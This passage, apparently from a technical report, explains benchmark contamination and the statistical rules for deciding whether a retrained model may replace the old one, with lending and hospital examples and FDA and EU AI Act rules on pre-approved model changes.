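*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for direct evidence in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake. It also reproduced 85% of the questions in the science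 test OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

When every reproduced question counted as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last of the four. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE's drop probably overstates how much the leak helped, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway.

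*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures the effect of a leak more directly, through an experiment. Singh wrote 2,048 new tasks, each with four possible answers and an invented fact needed to work out the right one. Singh then trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. Training on the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was almost as large when Singh reworded the tasks, so developers cannot rely on removing exact copies from the training text. The training data included each fact 64 times, so a real leak could have a larger or smaller effect.

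Altered tasks give less direct evidence. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the coding agent Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of familiar programming tasks but only 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or starting code. Some of the drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder.

New benchmarks may not stay uncontaminated for long. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy them to other websites and datasets. Developers then collect those copies along with other training text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended replacing that popular coding benchmark with SWE-bench Pro, partly because of contamination. Leading models' pass rates on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then investigated that benchmark too.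 The rise alone is not evidence of a leak, because models also became much better at coding in that period.

A lender or hospital can avoid much of this by keeping its test cases private. It should also check whether any outside model it buys could have learned from them.

### Running three sets together

A fixed test set allows comparisons over time, but its cases age and developers learn more about them. A refreshed set, which the lender replaces with recent cases at each update, stays current, but a higher score may only mean that the new cases are easier. The lender can test on both sets and add a file of past failures.

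| Set | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Comparing versions on the same cases over several years | Becomes outdated and wears out with use |
| Refreshed | Estimating performance on current cases | Scores from different years are not directly comparable |
| Past failures | Checking whether known faults have returned | Does not represent ordinary cases |

To interpret a score on a refreshed test set, the lender also has to score the previous model on the new cases. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, give a toy example in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*. A model scores 0.6 on its test set, and its updated version scores 0.8 on a new one. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new set, the whole gain comes from easier cases, but if it still scores 0.6, the whole gain comes from the update. The researchers call the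 difference between the two models' scores on the new set "learning".

In one simulation by Burgon and colleagues, the mix of chest X-rays changed twice over four updates, and the model got its highest score when the new test set was easiest for its predecessor. They also average the updated model's scores on earlier test sets, giving more weight to recent ones, and call the result "retention". A fall in retention matters if the hospital still treats the kinds of patients in those sets.

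Developers add each newly found serious mistake to the file of past failures. Waymo, for example, could keep every school-bus violation and replay it before each software release. If developers also train on those exact scenes, a good score may show only that the model has memorized them. They can instead train on similar scenes and use the original incidents only for testing.

The file cannot be used to estimate the overall failure rate, because it contains only cases that a model has failed on. Suppose the old model is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and those 1,000 make up the file. A new model gets 400 of them right but makes 400 new mistakes on the other 9,000. The new model scores 40% on the file and the old model scores 0%, although both are wrong on 10% of all cases.

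Past failures can still show where to look for new ones. After retraining, a hospital may need a doctor to spend 10 to 15 minutes checking each prediction, so it can review only a few. *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) ranks the cases partly by how close they are to known failures and partly by how much the model's behaviour has changed around them. In tests on four datasets, this found new failures earlier on average than the rival methods. This ranking relies on failures occurring in clusters, which is another reason a file of past failures is not a fair sample.

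Some researchers have proposed benchmarks that grow in a similar way. People collect cases that the latest model gets wrong, developers train on them, and the process repeats. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. The lender should therefore keep adding ordinary loans to its data as well as the ones its model got wrong.

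## Deciding whether a retrained model may replace the old one

Suppose the lender's current model decides 9,000 of 10,000 test loans correctly, and a retrained model decides 9,200 correctly. The retrained model corrects 500 of the old model's mistakes but gets 300 loans wrong that the old model got right. If most of those 300 applicants are self-employed, the lender may have good reason to keep the old model, even though the retrained one is more accurate overall.

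Engineers call the current model the incumbent and its proposed replacement the candidate. To choose between them, the lender must decide which new mistakes to accept and how much evidence it needs before switching.

### Cases that used to work

A negative flip is a case that the incumbent decided correctly and the candidate decides wrongly. A positive flip is the reverse. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, separate negative flips from forgetting, which is a fall in overall accuracy on older cases. If no earlier model did better than the incumbent on those cases, then

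forgetting = share of negative flips − share of positive flips

In one example, two updates to the same model cause equal forgetting on ten older cases, but one causes a single negative flip (a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) and the other causes three. If the forgetting is zero in both, the first update broke one case and fixed one, while the second broke three and fixed three. A developer who looks only at accuracy would see no difference between them.

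Ghiani and colleagues studied programs that detect malicious Android apps. Antivirus companies receive too many new apps to keep retraining on all of them, so they may continue training an existing detector on recent ones. After such updates, detectors missed as many as 3% to 6% of the malicious apps they had caught before. This matters because criminals reuse old malware or alter it slightly. Retraining on all past data at every update reduced the problem, but about 0.5% and 1.2% of malicious apps in two collections still went from caught to missed.

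Training lowers the average loss but does not specifically protect the cases that the incumbent already gets right. One remedy is to penalize the candidate when its output moves away from the incumbent's, more heavily on cases that the incumbent decided correctly. In many of the tests by Ghiani and colleagues, this cut negative flips by about half. The penalty can also limit the candidate's performance. With one training method, negative flips among malicious apps fell from 2.9% to 1.8%, but the detection rate fell from 85% to 81%, although the detector also raised fewer false alarms.

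A few serious flips can outweigh thousands of small improvements. Before its August 2025 software release, Waymo knew of no cars passing stopped school buses because of the faulty feature. A file of past failures would not have included stopped school buses, because the cars had been handling them correctly. Developers therefore also need a file of important cases that work now and must keep working.

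### "No harm detected" and "no worse"

The lender probably can't insist on zero negative flips, but it can require that no important slice gets worse by more than a set tolerance. Suppose the test data include 50 self-employed applicants, and the candidate makes three more mistakes on them than the incumbent. Its accuracy on that slice is 6 percentage points lower, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance, and a significance test would probably not detect harm. With only ten such applicants, harm would be even harder to detect. If the rule is to release the candidate unless someone detects harm, a harmful candidate is therefore more likely to be released when the lender tests less.

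*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares three rules. Let d be the measured change in the score (positive if the score improves), m the margin of error, and ε the tolerance.

| Rule | Release the candidate if | Effect of a larger margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | d ≥ −ε | The rule ignores it |
| No detected harm | d + m ≥ −ε | Easier to pass |
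| Non-inferiority | d − m ≥ −ε | Harder to pass |

Non-inferiority is a standard from drug trials, where a company may have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Suppose a candidate model is truly 20 points worse than the old one, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points, which gives a margin of about 16.4. The no-detected-harm rule allows release whenever the measured change is above −21.4, which happens 56% of the time. The point-estimate rule allows release about 7% of the time. The non-inferiority rule requires a measured improvement of at least 11.4 points, which happens less than 0.1% of the time.

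Zhang and colleagues also simulated a test with 32 slices of 512 cases each. The candidate was 2.2 points worse on one slice, just beyond the tolerance of 2 points, and 8 points better on all the others. The no-detected-harm rule released it in 99.7% of trials, the point-estimate rule in 41% and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%.

The no-detected-harm rule released the harmful candidate in 92.7% of trials with a single slice, and more often when slices were added. Statisticians who test many slices at once usually require stronger evidence of harm in each to avoid false alarms, but under this rule that makes real harm easier to miss. The non-inferiority rule needs no such adjustment because it can release a harmful candidate only if the harmful slice passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other slices there are.

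A good candidate has to pass on every slice too, which becomes harder as slices are added. When the candidate was truly one point better on every slice, the non-inferiority rule released it in 96% of trials with one slice but only 24% with 32. With 2,048 cases per slice instead of 512, the rule released it in nearly every trial.

When Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on real data, it kept the incumbent in all ten runs. They trained small networks to read handwritten digits and treated each digit as a slice. In the five runs where retraining covered all ten digits, the candidates, which blended the old and retrained networks, were on average slightly more accurate than the incumbent (about 95.5% compared with 94.8%). But each digit had only 35 to 37 test images, so the margin of error was about 41 points, compared with a tolerance of 3. Getting the margin below 3 points would take about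 6,700 images per digit, although a less cautious formula would need fewer. The experiment confirms that the fallback to the incumbent works, but does not show whether a developer with an ordinary budget could get a useful update approved.

A candidate can pass the slice test and still cause negative flips, because a slice's average can stay the same while the candidate breaks some cases and fixes others. The guarantee also covers only slices listed in advance, and only a candidate finalized before the test. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials.

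### Choosing and judging on different cases

Developers usually try many thresholds, settings and combinations of models, and propose the one with the best validation score. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often an accepted update is a "false improvement", meaning that it does no better than the current model on data set aside for a final check. Under the naive rule, which accepts any gain on the validation data, 19.1% of accepted updates on 11 datasets were false improvements.

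Small gains were the least reliable. Across five datasets, 38% to 64% of the updates with a validation gain of half a percentage point or less were false improvements, compared with 0% to 4% of those with a gain above two points. This may be because small gains are easy to get by luck. If two equally accurate models disagree on 5% of 1,800 validation cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.05/1,800), or about half a point. A gain of half a point is then only about one standard error, and luck is even more likely to produce it when the model is the best of the 173 options that Sunaryono's procedure usually tried. A gain of two points would be almost four standard errors.

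Sunaryono's method, BRIDGE, chooses and judges on different cases:

1. Divide the labelled validation cases into three parts.
2. Choose the best candidate on two parts, and compare it with the incumbent on the third. Do this three times, with a different part for the comparison each time.
3. Combine the three comparisons, resample the results 20,000 times, and calculate the gain in each resample.
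4. Accept the update if at least 95% of those gains are larger than half a point.
5. After acceptance, choose the final candidate again on all three parts.

Because of the last step, the candidate put into use may differ from the ones the method judged, so Sunaryono checked the final choice on the data he had set aside. On the 11 datasets, false improvements fell from 19.1% of accepted updates to 1.1%. The naive rule had accepted 459 updates with a gain of one point or less, 164 of them false improvements, while BRIDGE accepted none of the 459.

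An ordinary split into validation and test data is simpler and also works. On the same datasets, two versions of it had false-improvement rates of 1.3% and 3.2%, so BRIDGE was not much safer. BRIDGE's advantage was that it accepted more updates, about 26 per 100 decisions compared with 14 and 17, because it used every case both to choose updates and to judge them.

BRIDGE still rejected many good updates. When an update really gained more than half a point, BRIDGE accepted it in about 25 of 100 decisions, compared with about 60 for the naive rule. The updates in these tests were mostly new thresholds and blends of models. A model retrained on a growing dataset may change in more complicated ways, so the same error rates may not apply.

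A gate of this kind tests an update only against the score that the developer chose. In a test on 12 health-related tasks, none of the 1,199 updates that BRIDGE accepted was a false improvement. Per 1,000 patients, these updates correctly flagged 91 more people and wrongly flagged 197 more, raising the total flagged from 98 to 386. This was an improvement under the chosen score, which weighted one correct flag the same as four false ones, because 91 − 197/4 is about 42. A clinic that thought a correct flag was worth only two false ones would get 91 − 197/2, or about −8, and consider the same updates harmful.

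### Labels only where the models disagree

The non-inferiority test needs a lot of labels, and the lender waits two years for each one. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses the same fact as the ease.ml/ci system described earlier, that cases on which two models agree add nothing to the difference between their error rates. It follows that

|candidate's error rate − incumbent's error rate| ≤ share of cases on which they disagree

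For scores other than right or wrong, the right-hand side is multiplied by the largest loss that a single case can cause.

The lender can measure disagreement without any labels. Suppose it runs both models on 10,000 new applications, and they disagree on 30. With 95% confidence, the true disagreement rate is below about 0.41%, so the error rates differ by less than about 0.41 percentage points. If the lender tolerates a difference of half a percentage point, it can release the candidate without waiting two years. The rate of negative flips is also below about 0.41%, because every negative flip is a disagreement.

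When the models disagree more often, the lender needs labels, but only for the cases where they disagree. Suppose two equally accurate models disagree on 5% of cases. Estimating the difference in their accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 1,350 cases, of which about 68 need labels.

Balachandran's method, DISCERN, first checks whether unlabelled cases alone are enough to approve an update. If the old and new models disagree too often for that, it uses labels for a random sample of the disagreements. It needs more labels than the simple calculation suggests because it lets developers check the results continuously and stop once the evidence is strong enough, which would invalidate an ordinary test's guarantee.

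In experiments with a tolerance of one percentage point, DISCERN approved 56% of harmless updates without using any labels. For harmless updates with too much disagreement for this, it needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when every case was labelled and the same statistical method was used. It also detected 651 of 660 updates that raised the error rate by two percentage points or more, and raised no false alarms on harmless ones.

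The type of update sometimes predicted the harm poorly. Storing a model's numbers less precisely, a common way to make it cheaper to run, changed almost no decisions. Another way of shrinking the model, which an engineer might also assume is safe, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points.

The bound requires that two identical answers always get the same score. This excludes scores that depend on a model's stated confidence, although Balachandran extends the method to some of these. It also excludes scores that a person or another model gives to open-ended text, and scores based on people's preferences. Even without this requirement, two language models would disagree on nearly every case, because they rarely write the same long reply. The language models in the experiments had at most 1.4 billion parameters and only sorted text into categories. The method could not have certified the GPT-4o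 update of April 2025, whose fault was in the tone of its replies.

DISCERN also assumes that developers can get a label for any disagreement they select. But the lender has no outcomes for applicants whom the old model refused, so it may benefit most from the part of the method that needs no labels.

The old model's influence on the records can cause a worse error. In the earlier hospital example, the model flagged 200 patients, and extra treatment reduced the number who deteriorated from 100 to 20. If a retrained model flagged none of the 200, it would be right about 180 of them according to the records, and the old model would be right about only 20. Every statistical test described here would favour the retrained model, but 80 more patients would deteriorate if it replaced the old one. The hospital has to correct for the effect of treatment before it compares the models.

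### A slow decline through approved updates

Accuracy losses that are reasonable to allow in one update can add up over many. If each update may lower accuracy by half a point, ten approved updates can lower it by 5 points, even if every test was correct. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved.

The risk is greater for software, because a company can change it quickly and cheaply. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several approval policies for a diagnostic model. It measured the model's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. To be approved, a candidate model had to be better on one measure and at most 5 points worse on the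 other.

In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In the second, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. In the third, every proposal was a large improvement, so the best policy was to approve quickly.

| Policy | Final sensitivity, slow decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs | Average sensitivity, large improvements |
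|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all approved models, and limit the total risk of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Comparing each candidate only with the latest approved model allowed bio-creep. Specificity also fell, from 78.7% to 71.9%, so the final model was clearly worse than the first on both measures. Comparing candidates with the first model prevented this but did badly in the second simulation, because once the approved models had become much better than the first, a candidate could lose most of that progress and still pass.

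The policy in the last row did well in both simulations because it required a candidate to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. But it was slower to approve large improvements, so patients would have had a less sensitive model in the meantime. Feng and colleagues also found that it stopped working when the population changed so much that the better of two models later became the worse one. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

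Balachandran controls a related risk, the chance of ever wrongly approving an update, by giving each successive update a smaller share of a fixed error budget. This keeps the chance below a set limit, such as 5%, however many updates there are. But each correctly approved update can still bring a loss of up to the tolerance. To stop these losses from adding up, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed older model or setting a total tolerance for the whole series.

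*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents an approval policy that adapts to changing populations, approving updates quickly while results are stable and more cautiously when performance often drops. The policy can also abstain, leaving the decision to a doctor. If the population changes only gradually, the average loss stays below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a small margin. The method requires correct labels for a fresh sample of patients in every period, which many hospitals could not supply.

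### Changes that regulators approve in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to require companies to lock a learning algorithm before selling it as part of a medical device, and to submit later changes for separate review. In a 2019 discussion paper, it proposed letting companies describe future changes in advance. Feng explains that one part of the description would list the types of change, and the other would set out how the company would keep the device safe and effective after making them.

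This idea became the predetermined change control plan. FDA first issued guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices on December 4, 2024, and issued the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on August 18, 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). In Vecchione's summary of the final version, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should cover the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

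For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes in brain scans could plan to retrain it every year on new scans from the same types of scanner. The plan could require the retrained model to pass a non-inferiority test for each scanner type before it replaces the old one. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission. FDA's guidance makes recommendations and creates no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out.

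The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and most systems that score people's creditworthiness. Before a company can sell such a system, it must go through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

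For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Retraining is therefore easier for a company that has described it early and precisely. A hospital or other buyer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider under the Act, with the maker's legal duties.

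Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must also remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence future inputs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and Article 12 requires the system to keep logs automatically. Balachandran suggests that DISCERN's records, which include the tolerance, verdict and number of labels for each update, could serve as evidence for this monitoring, but does not claim that they would satisfy the law.

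The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its high-risk rules were originally due to apply to credit scoring from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Both systems leave the hardest choices to the company and the people who review its plan. A plan that requires a non-inferiority test can still be weak if its tolerance is large, its slices are too broad, or it compares each candidate only with the last approved model.

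### Harmful updates and delayed improvements

A strict rule blocks harmful updates but also delays useful ones. Suppose a hospital considers 100 updates, of which 80 are useful and 20 are harmful, and its test performs as it did in the 32-slice simulation. With 512 cases per slice, the non-inferiority rule lets through about 19 useful updates and, on average, 0.5 harmful ones. Compared with releasing everything, the hospital loses about 61 useful updates and avoids about 19.5 harmful ones. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful update does more than about three times as much damage as a useful one does good.

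With 2,048 cases per slice, the rule releases nearly all of the 80 useful updates and an average of 0.3 harmful ones. More test data therefore removes most of the conflict, so a developer who finds the rule too strict should first check whether the test set is too small.

How large a drop makes an update harmful is a judgement that more data cannot settle. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the candidate raised the average score by 7.7 points and was unacceptable only because one slice fell by 0.2 points more than the tolerance. Blocking the update is probably right if that slice is children near school buses, but if it is one of 32 similar bank branches, the lender may have set the tolerance too tightly. The lender should settle on a tolerance before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that lets its favoured candidate pass.

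Keeping the old model carries a risk too, since its accuracy can fall as conditions change. The time available for testing a replacement depends on how quickly conditions change and how soon outcomes arrive. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer model that helps to control a simulated metal 3D printer. When the material's properties drift, the system retrains the model on recent measurements and puts the new version into use only if a statistical test shows that it predicts better than the old one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between responding quickly and predicting reliably, although a printer constantly produces new measurements that can be used for testing.

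The lender waits two years for an outcome, so if it fully tested every update, its model could always be out of date. It could release an update at once if the retrained model rarely disagrees with the old one, both overall and in each important slice. Updates that would change many decisions would wait for the full test.
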